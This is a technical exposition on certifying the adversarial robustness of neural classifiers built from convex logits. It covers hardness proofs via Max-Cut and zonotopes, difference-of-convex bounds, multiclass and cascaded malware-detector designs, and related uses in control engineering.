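The convex classifiers tested in 2023 had a single output, but a classifier for ten kinds of object needs ten logits. Pfrommer and colleagues considered making every logit convex and rejected this design because two or more convex logits "would not yield any tractable certificates". The decision function between two classes would be one convex function minus another, which is in general neither convex nor concave.

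A network with one input shows what goes wrong. Let the two logits be

g1(x) = 1 and g2(x) = 10·max(0, x − 0.1).

Both logits are convex. At x = 0 the first is 1 and the second is 0, and the decision function g1 − g2 has slope zero. Its tangent is a flat line at height 1, so the tangent-plane formula gives an unlimited certified radius. But the second logit starts to rise at x = 0.1, equals the first at 0.2 and exceeds it beyond that, which changes the predicted class.

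This decision function is concave because g1 is constant, so checking both ends of an interval would still find its minimum. Adding 20·max(0, x − 0.3) to g1 makes that check fail too. The decision function then falls to −1 at x = 0.3, climbs back to zero at 0.4 and stays positive beyond that. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the tangent has height 1 everywhere and the decision function equals 1 at both ends, yet the second class wins between 0.2 and 0.4.

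Two methods fail on the example, but another might still work. With one input and one hidden layer, the minimum is easy to find because it lies at a crease or at an end of the interval. Proving that a problem is hard takes a reduction, which turns every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) would also solve thousands of others, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

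### One convex logit against a constant

Suppose one logit is a constant c and the other is convex. The classifier predicts the constant class throughout a ball if the convex logit stays below c there, so exact verification means finding the maximum of a convex function. This is already NP-hard over an l-infinity ball.

The proof uses a problem called Max-Cut. Take a set of points with links between some pairs, and divide the points into two groups so that as many links as possible run from one group to the other. To turn this into a verification task, give each point i an input x_i between −1 and 1, and define

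g2(x) = ½ · (the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all linked pairs).

Since |x_i − x_j| = max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i), g2 is an input-convex network with one hidden layer and two units per link. At a corner of the cube, every x_i is either 1 or −1, so the corner divides the points into two groups. A link between the groups adds 1 to g2 and a link within a group adds nothing, so g2 counts the links that the division cuts. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, as *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* (2018) notes in a similar proof, so the maximum of g2 over the whole cube is the size M of the largest cut.

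Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies g2 by the same number, so the maximum of g2 over the l-infinity ball of radius r is r·M. If the other logit is a constant c > 0, the exact robustness radius at the origin is c/M, so any method that computes this radius also gives M. For example, if three points are all linked to each other, the best division into two groups cuts two links, so M = 2 and c = 1 gives a radius of 0.5.

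*Convex Optimization* (2014) writes Max-Cut with the squares (x_i − x_j)² instead of absolute values, and attributes the difficulty to the requirement that every input be 1 or −1. But *Lecture Notes* (2019) shows for a related quadratic function that the optimum stays the same when the inputs can be any point in the solid cube, so the problem is NP-hard even over a convex set of inputs.

Certifying the non-sensitive class of a two-class convex classifier is the same problem, because it requires showing that the maximum of g over the ball is at most zero.

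Of the three usual norms, only l1 makes the maximum easy to compute, because its balls have few corners. For a network like g2, the maximum over the l2 ball of radius 1 equals the length of the network's longest slope vector. Froese and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Shenmaier that finding this length is NP-hard.

An approximate answer can be much easier to compute. In 1995, Goemans and Williamson showed that a semidefinite relaxation of Max-Cut gives an upper bound that exceeds M by at most about 14%. Using that bound instead of M would certify at least 87.8% of the true radius. This guarantee depends on the special form of g2, and there is no comparable guarantee when both logits can vary freely.

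### Every ReLU network is a difference of two convex functions

Two convex logits can together reproduce the decisions of any two-class ReLU network. This follows from an identity that Zimmermann and Loho use to split trained networks into two parts:

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

If a and b are convex functions of the input, so is max(a, b). Applying a ReLU to a − b gives max(a, b) − b, which is therefore also a difference of convex functions. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) credits Awasthi and colleagues with the layer-by-layer version of this argument.

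Suppose that the outputs of one layer are p − q, where every entry of p and q is convex. Let the next layer have weights W and constants b. Write W as W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ holds the sizes of the negative ones. Now define

A = W⁺·p + W⁻·q + b

B = W⁻·p + W⁺·q.

A and B are both convex because they combine convex functions with nonnegative weights, and A − B is the weighted sum that enters the next layer. Each output of that layer is max(0, A − B) = max(A, B) − B, so the new p is max(A, B) and the new q is B. The recursion starts with q = 0 at the first hidden layer, because that layer's outputs are already convex.

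For example, the network

max(0, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x))

has a tent-shaped graph with height 1 at x = 0 and height zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. The recursion gives A = 1 and B = |x|, so the tent equals max(1, |x|) − |x|. Both parts are convex, although the tent is not.

The argument extends to any number of classes. Each logit of a ReLU network can be written as G_i − H_i, where G_i and H_i are both convex. Adding the sum of all the H's to every logit turns logit i into G_i plus the H's of the other classes, which is convex. This leaves the differences between logits unchanged, so every ReLU classifier has an equivalent with only convex logits that makes the same predictions with the same margins at every input.

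The construction needs about two numbers for each original unit, so a fast verifier for networks with all-convex logits could also verify ReLU networks in general quickly. Because a somewhat larger network with all-convex logits can make the same decisions as any ReLU network, requiring every logit to be convex cannot make worst-case verification easier.

Sreekumar and colleagues prove that a linear program like the one for input-convex networks represents each convex part, G and H, exactly. Minimising either one alone over an l1 or l-infinity ball is therefore easy, and only minimising their difference, G − H, is hard.

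The split also causes numerical problems. Positive and negative contributions no longer cancel within each part, so the values grow rapidly with depth. Zimmermann and Loho applied the split to VGG16 and ResNet18, two standard image networks, to map the image regions that influence a prediction. They used 64-bit arithmetic and shifted both parts by the same amount to keep the values in range. The shifts cancel in the difference, so the prediction stays the same.

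### Comparing two zonotopes

The reduction from general networks does not show whether verification is hard because of the depth, the number of outputs or the shape of the ball. Earlier proofs needed either several outputs or an unlimited number of layers. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make verification hard, and that the problem is equivalent to a question about geometric shapes called zonotopes.

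A zonotope is built from a list of arrows w1, …, wm. It contains every point t1·w1 + … + tm·wm with each t between 0 and 1. Two arrows in a plane give a parallelogram, and three perpendicular arrows of equal length give a cube. To go as far as possible in a direction x, set t = 1 for every arrow with w·x > 0 and t = 0 for the rest. The zonotope's reach in direction x is therefore

max(0, w1·x) + … + max(0, wm·x).

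This is an input-convex network with one hidden layer and no biases. A positive output weight makes no difference because it only rescales the vector.

If one such logit gives the reach of a zonotope P and another gives the reach of a zonotope Q, the first is never smaller than the second exactly when Q lies inside P. If Q is inside P, it cannot reach further than P in any direction. If some point of Q is outside P, a plane separates that point from P, and Q reaches further than P in the direction perpendicular to the plane and away from P.

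For example, consider the decision function

max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − max(0, x1 + x2).

P has arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is the unit square. Q has the single arrow (1, 1), so it is the square's diagonal. The diagonal lies inside the square, so the decision function is never negative. Replacing x1 + x2 with x1 − x2 turns Q into the segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1), which leaves the square. In the direction (1, −1), the square reaches 1 and the segment reaches 2, so the decision function at (1, −1) is −1.

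In two dimensions a drawing settles the matter. In 100 dimensions, 100 arrows are enough to describe a cube with 2¹⁰⁰ corners, and checking whether one zonotope contains another is NP-hard in general. (Theorists call it coNP-hard, because a "no" is the answer that has a short proof, namely a point of Q outside P. A fast algorithm for either kind of problem would give one for the other.)

The size and shape of the ball do not matter, because these decision functions scale with the input. If f is the decision function and λ is positive, then f(λ·x) = λ·f(x). In the second example, f is −1 at (1, −1) and −0.001 at (0.001, −0.001). So if f is negative anywhere, it is negative somewhere in every ball around the origin, whatever the ball's size or norm. The problem therefore stays hard even over the l1 ball, where a single convex logit is easy to maximise. Froese and colleagues extend the 2024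 result to every set of inputs that contains an open region, and conclude that the difficulty comes from the network, not the set.

The logits tie at the origin, whereas a real certificate usually starts from a positive margin. Adding 1 to the first logit creates a positive margin without making the problem easier. If the original f is negative in some direction, moving far enough in that direction outweighs the added 1, so certifying a large enough ball still requires deciding whether f is ever negative. In the second example, the new decision function first reaches zero at an l-infinity distance of 1.

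When both logits can vary, approximation is also hard. The 2024 results imply that it is NP-hard to estimate the maximum of a network with one hidden layer within any fixed factor, even when the set of inputs has flat faces. A verifier therefore cannot rely on an approximation guarantee like the one for Max-Cut.

### How the difficulty grows with the number of inputs

Verification can still be fast for networks with few inputs, even though the general problem is NP-hard. The creases of n hidden units in a single layer cut the input space into regions where the decision function is linear, and a verifier can check each region with a linear program. With 100 units, there are at most 5,051 regions for two inputs but up to about 19 trillion for ten, which would take about 600 years to check at a thousand regions per second. The time grows roughly as nᵈ for d inputs.

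Froese and colleagues proved in 2026 that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. Under standard assumptions, this rules out every algorithm in which the power of n, the number of units, stays fixed as d grows. One example is an algorithm that takes time proportional to 2ᵈ·n², which would need only about ten million steps for ten inputs and 100 units. If certain logic problems need exponential time, as most researchers assume, the power must grow in proportion to d. Listing the regions is then close to the best possible method in the worst case.

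Their proof starts from a graph whose points have k colours, and from the question of whether it contains k points, one of each colour, that are all linked to each other. The network has one input per colour. Each point receives a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of points have the same sum, and an input selects a point by being equal to its number. The network adds up two kinds of narrow spike, each of height 1 and each made from three ReLU units:

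- for every point, a spike where its colour's input equals its number;
- for every link, a spike where the two colours' inputs add up to the sum of the two points' numbers.

Suppose the red points have numbers 1 and 2, the blue points have 4 and 8, and the only link joins 1 to 8. At the input (1, 8), both point spikes and the link spike are at full height, so the output is 3. At (1, 4), the output is 2 because there is no link spike at a sum of 5. In general, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the group and at least 1 lower if it doesn't, so finding the maximum determines whether the graph contains the group. A further step replaces the constants with an extra input, which makes the function scale with its inputs and turns the problem into one about zonotopes.

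The time to list the regions also grows with depth, roughly as n^(dL) for a network with L hidden layers. Froese and colleagues prove that if depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

### What convexity still makes easy

Some properties of a single convex logit remain easy to compute, such as its Lipschitz constant in the l1 norm. For ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer, computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in every lp norm, and with two hidden layers even a rough estimate is NP-hard. For input-convex networks, Froese and colleagues prove that the l1 constant can be computed in polynomial time with 2d linear programs, where d is the number of inputs. The l-infinity constant takes 2ᵈ linear programs, which is practical only when d is small.

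The l1 constant is the largest absolute entry of any slope, so finding it requires the steepest slope in both directions along each coordinate axis. A convex function's slope in a fixed direction never decreases as one moves that way, so it is largest far from the origin, where the network's added constants no longer affect it. One can therefore delete the constants and evaluate the network at the 2d inputs with a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. The largest result is the l1 constant.

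For max(0, x1) + 2·max(0, x2) − 1, the four results are 1, 0, 2 and 0, so the constant is 2. A CIFAR-10 network needs 6,144 evaluations per logit, which can be reused for new images. The l-infinity constant requires an evaluation at every combination of 1s and −1s, and for the Max-Cut network it equals M. The sum of two logits' constants bounds how fast their difference can change, which gives a valid but often small certified radius.

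If the difference between two trained convex logits happens to be convex, the tangent-plane certificate applies to it. Checking this is easy with one hidden layer. Units can offset one another only if their creases coincide, so one can group the units by crease and check that each group bends the function upwards overall. Froese and colleagues prove, by a reduction from the same graph problem, that deciding convexity is hard with two or more hidden layers. *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* proves a similar result for polynomials.

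### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems concern the worst case. The network built from a coloured graph has thousands of deliberately placed spikes, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to verify. The difficulty also depends on the size of the ball, because a ReLU unit whose crease misses the ball is linear inside it. If only 12 units can switch on or off within the ball, there are at most 4,096 cases to check, however large the network is.

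General verifiers exploit this. In tests by Pfrommer and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN took only seconds per check on a network with 200 hidden units, although no program could go through all 2²⁰⁰ on/off combinations of these units.

General verifiers and Lipschitz bounds can certify networks with several convex logits, as they can certify other networks, so the remark that such networks yield no tractable certificates is too strong if taken literally. However, convexity no longer provides a certificate that is easy to compute.

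The difference-of-convex form can also speed up the search for adversarial examples. Sreekumar and colleagues designed a method for planning problems that contain a trained network. It minimises the decision function G − H by repeatedly replacing H with its tangent plane at the current point and solving the resulting convex problem. On one family of planning problems, it found the best solution about five times faster than a leading commercial tool. But the tangent plane lies on or below H, so G minus the plane is never lower than G − H. Like other attacks, the method can therefore find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out.

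### Networks trained with a convex logit for every class

Sivaprasad and colleagues trained many networks with one convex logit per class, aiming for accurate classifiers that overfit less. They did not report certified radii. In a small experiment with two classes of points in a plane, a network with a single convex output learned a convex boundary around one class, while a network with two convex outputs learned a nonconvex boundary that followed the data more closely.

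The table gives test accuracy in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, STL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. DenseNet is a convolutional network with many connections between layers.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | All logits convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 99.16 | 99.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 90.61 | 90.58 |
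| SVHN | Fully connected | 86.19 | 86.37 |
| STL-10 | Fully connected | 52.32 | 54.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fully connected | 32.68 | 41.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 94.06 | 91.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 69.5 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 75.36 | 68.53 |

The convex versions match or outperform ordinary fully connected networks, but they fall two to seven percentage points behind the ordinary versions of stronger architectures. Since all-convex logits can represent any ReLU classifier, this gap must come from the limited size of the networks or the difficulty of training them. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that better designs could raise the training accuracy.

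They also describe their networks as robust, but they mean robust to wrong labels in the training data, which doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve by altering an image. After they randomised 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels, a convolutional network with convex logits finished training at 56.2% test accuracy, against 27.75% for an ordinary one. Stopping each network at its peak test accuracy would have removed most of this advantage, since the peaks were 61.48% and 60.24%.

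They found that the networks kept their good properties even when trained without a sign constraint on the batch-normalisation scales. This choice would matter for any proof, because without the constraint even the individual logits might not be convex.

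## Extending the certificate to more than two classes

In an appendix on classifiers with more than two classes, Pfrommer and colleagues propose a network with a convex logit for the sensitive class and concave logits for all the others. The sensitive logit minus any other is then always convex, which would not be guaranteed if both logits were convex.

### One convex logit and several concave ones

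Let class 1 be the sensitive class, with a convex logit g1, and let the other logits g2, …, gc be concave. All of them take the features φ(x) as their input. The decision function between class 1 and class i is g1 − gi, which is convex in the features. An input that the network assigns to class 1 therefore has a certified radius against each rival class:

r_i = (g1 − gi) / (Lip(φ) · ‖v1 − vi‖*).

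Here v1 is a subgradient of g1 at φ(x), and vi is the slope of a plane that touches gi from above at the same point. Within the smallest of these radii, no other class can score higher than class 1, so the prediction does not change.

For example, take two inputs, no feature map and the logits

g1 = |x1| + |x2|

g2 = 1 − |x1|

g3 = 2 − 2·max(0, x2).

At (2, 1) the logits are 3, −1 and 0, so the network predicts class 1. The two decision functions are

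g1 − g2 = 2|x1| + |x2| − 1

g1 − g3 = |x1| + |x2| + 2·max(0, x2) − 2.

At (2, 1), the margins against classes 2 and 3 are 4 and 3, and their gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 3), with l2 lengths 2.24 and 3.16. Dividing each margin by the length of its gradient gives l2 radii of 1.79 and 0.95, and the certified radius is the smaller of these, 0.95. This radius is exact here because the margin against class 3 falls linearly to zero at (1.7, 0.1). The same gradients give certified radii of 1 in the l1 norm and 0.75 in the l-infinity norm.

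The certificate must check every rival class because the runner-up does not always have the smallest radius. At (1, 1.1) the logits are 2.1, 0 and −0.2, so class 2 is the runner-up. Its l2 radius is 0.94, but the radius for class 3 is only 0.73 because the lead over class 3 can shrink faster. Merging the rivals into a single logit by taking their maximum does not work either, since the maximum of concave functions is not generally concave. A ten-class network therefore needs one forward pass and up to ten backward passes, one per logit.

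The certificate covers only inputs that the network assigns to class 1. If the network predicts class 2, class 2's lead over class 1 is concave, so evaluating it at the corners of an l1 ball can show that class 1 does not overtake class 2 anywhere in the ball. Class 2's lead over class 3 is a difference of two concave functions, so the same check cannot rule out that class 3 overtakes class 2.

Nobody appears to have tested this design with more than two classes. Pfrommer and colleagues describe it in a paragraph and say that multiclass extensions are outside the scope of their work. Anderson's 2024 thesis repeats the proposal without adding an experiment. The design's accuracy is hard to predict from results for related networks. Sivaprasad and colleagues reached 90.6% on CIFAR-10 with ten convex logits, whose differences can take almost any shape, but two-class convex classifiers reached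 only about 70% on cats and dogs. A convex-concave network would have the flexibility of the ten-logit network when it compares two non-sensitive classes, but would be restricted like the two-class classifiers when it compares one of them with the sensitive class.

### A separate convex region for each rival

That restriction is milder than it is with a single convex output, which forces all non-sensitive inputs into one convex set. Here each rival class outscores class 1 on its own convex set, and the union of these sets need not be convex. In the worked example, the network assigns (0, 0.9) to class 2 and (1.9, 0) to class 3, but the point halfway between them to class 1. A single convex output could not produce this classification without a feature map.

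The difference could matter for real images. Suppose cats are the sensitive class among the ten in CIFAR-10. A single convex region would have to contain 45,000 training images from the other nine classes and exclude 5,000 cats. The coin-tossing bound, which implied that cats and dogs were almost certain to be separable, doesn't help with a hull this large because it only works for fewer than about 6,144 points. With nine concave logits, each region only has to contain the 5,000 images of one class, which is below that limit.

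The rival logits do not even have to stand for different classes. Recall the cluster inside a ring, where no convex function can separate the two if the cluster is the sensitive class. Give the cluster the constant logit 0 and the ring four logits:

x1 − 1.2, −x1 − 1.2, x2 − 1.2 and −x2 − 1.2.

All four functions are linear and therefore concave. No coordinate of a cluster point exceeds 1 in absolute value, so all four functions are negative there and the cluster's logit is the largest. Every point on the ring of radius 2 has a coordinate with absolute value at least 1.41, so at least one of the four functions is positive there. At the centre of the cluster, the certified l2 radius is 1.2, which equals the true radius. The earlier solution, which used absolute values as features, certifies only 0.85 at the same point, although its true radius is also about 1.2.

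With enough concave logits, this trick can imitate any two-class ReLU classifier and still allow a certificate for the sensitive class. Anderson and colleagues prove that every ReLU network with one output computes a minimum of finitely many convex functions, each a maximum of planes. Negating those convex functions gives concave logits, and adding a constant logit of 0 for the sensitive class reproduces the network's decisions, apart from how it treats ties. The number of logits required can be enormous, so this result doesn't contradict the proofs that verification is hard.

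Anderson and colleagues trained a classifier of exactly this form, a minimum of 15 convex functions, to tell 3s from 8s, and it is the closest thing to a published test. Its certified l-infinity radii were larger than those alpha-beta-CROWN found for a small ReLU network of similar accuracy. The comparison is not clean, because the researchers trained the two networks to resist attacks of different sizes. They left classifiers with several outputs to future work.

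### Why this cannot protect every class

Suppose that classes 1 and 2 each need protection from the other. The tangent-plane certificate for class 1 requires g1 − g2 to be convex, and the certificate for class 2 requires g2 − g1 to be convex. The function h = g1 − g2 is then both convex and concave. Its chords lie neither below its graph nor above it, so

h(t·x + (1 − t)·z) = t·h(x) + (1 − t)·h(z)

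for all inputs x and z and every t between 0 and 1. Only a linear function plus a constant, called an affine function, satisfies this equation everywhere.

If the certificate must protect every class against every other, all differences between logits must be affine. Each logit is therefore the first logit, g1, plus an affine function. Although g1 may be a deep network, it cancels whenever the classifier compares two logits, so the classifier makes the same predictions as a linear one. With a feature map, the classifier is linear in the features. No published source seems to state this limit, but it follows from the definitions of convex and concave functions.

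Longer loops lead to the same result. If predictions of class 1 must be certified against changes to class 2, class 2 against class 3, and class 3 against class 1, then g1 − g2, g2 − g3 and g3 − g1 must all be convex. They add up to zero, so each one is the negative of a sum of two convex functions. Each is therefore concave as well as convex, which makes it affine.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives a simple certificate for every class of a linear classifier. To certify a prediction within an l-infinity radius ε, the predicted class's score must exceed each other class's score by more than ε times the l1 norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. For an l2 radius, the l2 norm replaces the l1 norm. This is the tangent-plane formula with a constant gradient, and the resulting radius is exact.

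With a feature map φ, a linear classifier can have curved or bent boundaries. The function 1.7 − |x1| − |x2|, which separates the cluster from the ring, is linear in the features (x, |x|), so it certifies both classes. At the ring point (2, 0) it gives an l-infinity radius of 0.15, half the true distance. But all the flexibility has to come from φ, and a more flexible φ tends to have a larger Lipschitz constant, which shrinks the radii. In the extreme case, φ is a deep network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, and adding the linear layer gives an ordinary Lipschitz network in which convexity no longer contributes anything.

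### Protecting a group of classes

An attacker may not care about every change of label. For example, a malware writer gains little if the detector mistakes one malware family for another. In this case, one can give every malware family a convex logit and every harmless class a concave one.

Each malware logit minus each harmless logit is then convex. If the logit of family s is above that of harmless class n at some input, the usual formula gives a radius r(s, n) within which the logit of n stays below that of s. Each harmless class has a largest such radius over all families. Within the smallest of these largest radii, every harmless logit stays below at least one malware logit, so the highest logit belongs to some malware family. The label can still change from one family to another, because the difference between two malware logits need not be convex or concave.

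The two kinds of robustness can differ widely. Let families A and B have logits |x1| and |x2|, and let "clean" have the constant logit 1. At (3, 2.9) the classifier predicts A. A change of l2 length about 0.07 can change the label to B, but changing it to "clean" requires a length of at least 2.

The convex version of this group certificate follows from the rules for combining convex functions and, like the affine limit, seems to have no published source. The guarantee itself appeared earlier in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which lists, for each class, the other classes that would do harm if an attacker made the network predict them. It counts an input as certified if a lower bound on its own class's lead over each of those classes is nonnegative throughout the ball.

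Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain the same kind of guarantee from noisy votes. In their formula, the certified l2 radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where p is the winning class's share of the vote and q is the largest share of any harmful class. The standard radius uses the runner-up's share for q, whether or not that class is harmful. Suppose σ = 1 and the votes are 50% for family A, 40% for family B and 10% for "clean". The standard radius is 0.13, but the radius against "clean" is 0.64. (In practice, one has to replace the shares with confidence bounds from a finite sample.) Unlike convex logits, smoothing works for any list of harmful errors, including cats taken for dogs together with dogs taken for cats.

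Lipschitz bounds can also certify robustness for groups of classes. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) let a designer specify sets of labels that the classifier may confuse with one another, such as the 20 groups of five related classes in CIFAR-100. Some set of top-ranked classes, all from one group, must remain the top-ranked set throughout the ball, which is a stricter condition than keeping the label within its group. The network has an extra output for rejecting inputs that it cannot certify. Leino and Fredrikson also applied this approach to a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where one forward pass certified a safety property that earlier formal methods had taken hours to verify.

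### A certified first stage

Pfrommer and colleagues also propose a simpler design, which they did test. A two-class convex classifier first separates the sensitive inputs from the rest, and its certificates apply to that decision. A second network of any kind then assigns the more detailed label.

The test used the Malimg malware files. The first stage classified each file as "clean" or "malware". Files labelled "malware" went to the second stage, a ResNet-18 with no certificate of its own, which sorted them into 24 malware families. As in the two-class experiments, the "clean" files were actually a 25th malware family, Allaple.A. The combined system labelled 96.5% of the files correctly, although the families vary greatly in size and a few were hard to tell apart. The first stage alone had scored 97.9% in the two-class test. If it was as accurate here, it caused more than half of the combined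 system's errors.

The certified radii varied by family. Anderson's plots for four of the most common families show radii of very roughly 5,000 to 12,000 in the l1 norm, 50 to 90 in l2 and 0.14 to 0.24 in l-infinity. An l1 radius just above 5,000 covers any change to 5,000 bytes, or about 2% of the file. An l-infinity radius of 0.14 allows every byte, which has a value from 0 to 255, to change by up to 35.

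Families with large radii in one norm also tended to have large radii in the others. Some of this correlation is expected, because each of the three radii is the same output divided by a norm of the same gradient. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that families with larger radii lie further from the clean files. This is plausible, but the certified radius is only a lower bound on that distance, and it may be closer to the true distance for some families than for others.

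The certificates do not protect the family name, and an attacker may be able to change it by altering the file very slightly. This matters if the response depends on the name, for example if a company isolates a computer infected with ransomware but only schedules a clean-up for adware. Neither these certificates nor the two-class ones cover clean files or malware that the first stage already labels "clean".

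The second stage also must not be able to reverse the first stage's decision. In the Malimg system, the second stage is a ResNet-18 that can only choose among malware families. If it could also output "clean", an attacker could get malware labeled clean by attacking the ResNet-18, without changing the certified decision.

A single network with 24 convex malware logits and one concave logit for "clean" could both detect malware and identify its family. The maximum of the malware logits is convex, so the choice between malware and clean would again use a convex decision function. The advantage of the two-stage system is that it chooses the family with an ordinary network, which has no sign constraints. When there are several harmless classes, the single network has the advantage that each can have its own convex region, while the two-stage system has to fit them all into one.

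### Longer sequences

A designer can handle more than two classes by adding stages. Suppose one convex classifier detects ransomware, a second detects other malware among the remaining files, and everything left over is labelled "clean". If the first classifier's result is positive, the label "ransomware" is certified. For a file labelled "other malware", the second classifier's positive result is certified, but the first classifier's negative result is not. A small change to the file may therefore turn its label into "ransomware", but not into "clean".

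The same guarantee holds for any number of stages in order of severity, so no change within the certified radius can move an input to a less serious label. A single network can also provide this guarantee. Suppose p and q are convex functions, and the logits are 0 for clean files, p for other malware and p + q for ransomware. The logit of a more serious class minus that of a less serious one is then always p, q or p + q. The certificate works because these differences are convex, as well as the logits themselves. The affine limit does not apply, because the certificate only rules out changes to less serious labels, so the protected pairs of classes never form a loop.

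Whether a certificate holds for the whole system depends on what triggers the hand-over from one stage to the next. In the malware system, the trigger is the first classifier's prediction, which is exactly what the certificate covers. Cascading ensembles instead hand over when a model cannot certify its prediction. They try several certified models in a fixed order, return the first certified prediction, and treat its certificate as valid for the whole system. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that this is unsound even if every model's own certificates are correct.

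Mangal and colleagues' counterexample needs only two models. At an input x, the first model cannot certify its answer, so the system returns the second model's certified answer, "malware". At a nearby input, the first model certifies the answer "clean", so the system returns that instead. Both models' guarantees still hold, but the system's label has changed within the radius it reported as certified. Mangal and colleagues used this principle to attack published ensembles for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on up to 88% of the inputs that an ensemble had classified correctly and reported as certified. One ensemble with a reported certified accuracy of 97% had an accuracy of 11% under attack.

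Convex classifiers could have the same problem. A designer might accept a convex classifier's answer "malware" only if its certified radius is at least 10, and otherwise use a more accurate ordinary network. If the file were altered slightly, the convex classifier would still answer "malware", but its certified radius might drop to 9. The ordinary network would then decide, and it might answer "clean". Mangal and colleagues show that a weighted vote among certified models avoids this problem, provided the vote counts both the answers and the certificates correctly.

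### One classifier per class

The one-versus-all method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Certifying the prediction requires a lower bound on that class's score and an upper bound on each of the others. If all the scores are convex, the upper bounds are hard to compute, as in any other network with only convex logits. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the one-versus-all method against attackers who tamper with the training data. It minimises the predicted class's score over all permitted attacks, maximises every other score, and certifies the prediction only if the predicted class's minimum is higher than every other class's maximum.

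The difficulty disappears if the system does not have to choose a single class. In Hoedt and Klambauer's toxicity network, a molecule can fail any number of the twelve tests. Each output has its own threshold, so the two-class certificate applies to each "toxic" answer separately. A malware detector could likewise attach several tags to a file. If it tagged a file as both ransomware and spyware, an attacker could not remove either tag with a change within that tag's certified radius, but might still be able to add false tags.

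## What can still be certified for a difference of convex functions

Verifying a classifier with several convex logits is NP-hard, which rules out only a fast method that always gives the exact answer. A certificate needs only a lower bound on the decision function, and the convex parts make some lower bounds easy to compute. These bounds are always valid but sometimes much too low.

### A tangent for one part, corners for the other

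Write the decision function as f = g − h, where g and h are convex. If every logit is convex, g is the predicted class's logit and h is a rival's. Let v be a subgradient of g at the input x. Replacing g with its tangent plane gives

f(z) ≥ g(x) + v·(z − x) − h(z) for every z.

The right-hand side equals f at x. It is a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave and its minimum over an l1 ball is at one of the 2d corners. If it is positive at every corner, the prediction holds throughout the ball.

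In the earlier example with g = 1 and h = 10·max(0, x − 0.1), the tangent-plane formula wrongly gave an unlimited radius at x = 0. Since g is constant, replacing it with its tangent loses nothing. At the right-hand corner r, the bound is 1 − 10·(r − 0.1), which reaches zero at r = 0.2, the exact radius. Adding 20·max(0, x − 0.3) to g does not change its tangent at 0, so the certified radius is still 0.2, which is still exact. For r = 0.5, evaluating f at both ends wrongly suggested that the prediction was safe, but the bound at the right-hand corner is −3, so it does not certify the prediction.

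The bound is too low wherever g bends upwards. For example, if g = 1 + 10·max(0, x − 0.05) and h is the same as before, g starts rising before h does, and just as steeply, so f never falls below 1 and the prediction at 0 never changes. But the tangent to g at 0 is flat, so the certified radius is still only 0.2. Splitting the interval at 0 makes it possible to certify every radius. On the right half, the line 0.5 + 10x also lies on or below g and keeps the bound at 0.5 or more. On the left half, the original tangent keeps the bound at 1. In high dimensions, however, this kind of splitting can take exponentially many pieces.

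The certified radius also depends on the choice of g and h. Adding 25x² to both parts of the first example leaves f unchanged but shrinks the radius from 0.2 to about 0.15. For ordinary ReLU networks, the radius will probably be small, because the layer-by-layer split produces two parts that grow much larger than their difference. Networks trained with all-convex logits don't need this split.

Checking one l1 radius for a CIFAR-10 network with ten convex logits would take one gradient and 6,144 forward passes. Each pass computes all ten logits, so the same passes cover all nine other classes. The method works whichever class the network predicts, but nobody appears to have tried it on a classifier.

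### Guarantees for control systems

The published uses of this bound appear to be in control engineering. A model predictive controller chooses a system's inputs by repeatedly predicting how the system will respond. In the "tube" version, it predicts a sequence of sets that must contain the system's state despite disturbances. The designer has to prove that every state in one set moves into the next.

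Badalamenti, Borja-Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems*, give such a proof for systems whose equations are differences of convex functions. Each set is a polytope, so they need an upper bound on how far the next state can move towards each face. They replace one convex part with its tangent, which leaves a convex function on or above the true one, and check that function at the polytope's corners. The classifier bound uses the same method with the signs reversed. The conditions at the corners are convex, so they can choose the sets and the control inputs together by solving a single convex program. They note that the result depends on the decomposition, and leave a systematic choice of the tangent points to future research.

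Some controllers learn the two convex parts from data. *Handling nonlinearities and uncertainties of fed-batch cultivations with difference of convex functions* (2023) does this for a bioreactor, using a neural network with convex structure. The error of a tangent to a convex function is convex, so its largest value over a polytope is at a corner and the error bound is tight. The polytopes used are simplices, which have only d + 1 corners to check in d dimensions. *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) applies similar bounds to a trained model of a patient's response. Such guarantees cover the learned model and the range of error the designer allows for, so they no longer hold if the real system falls outside that range.

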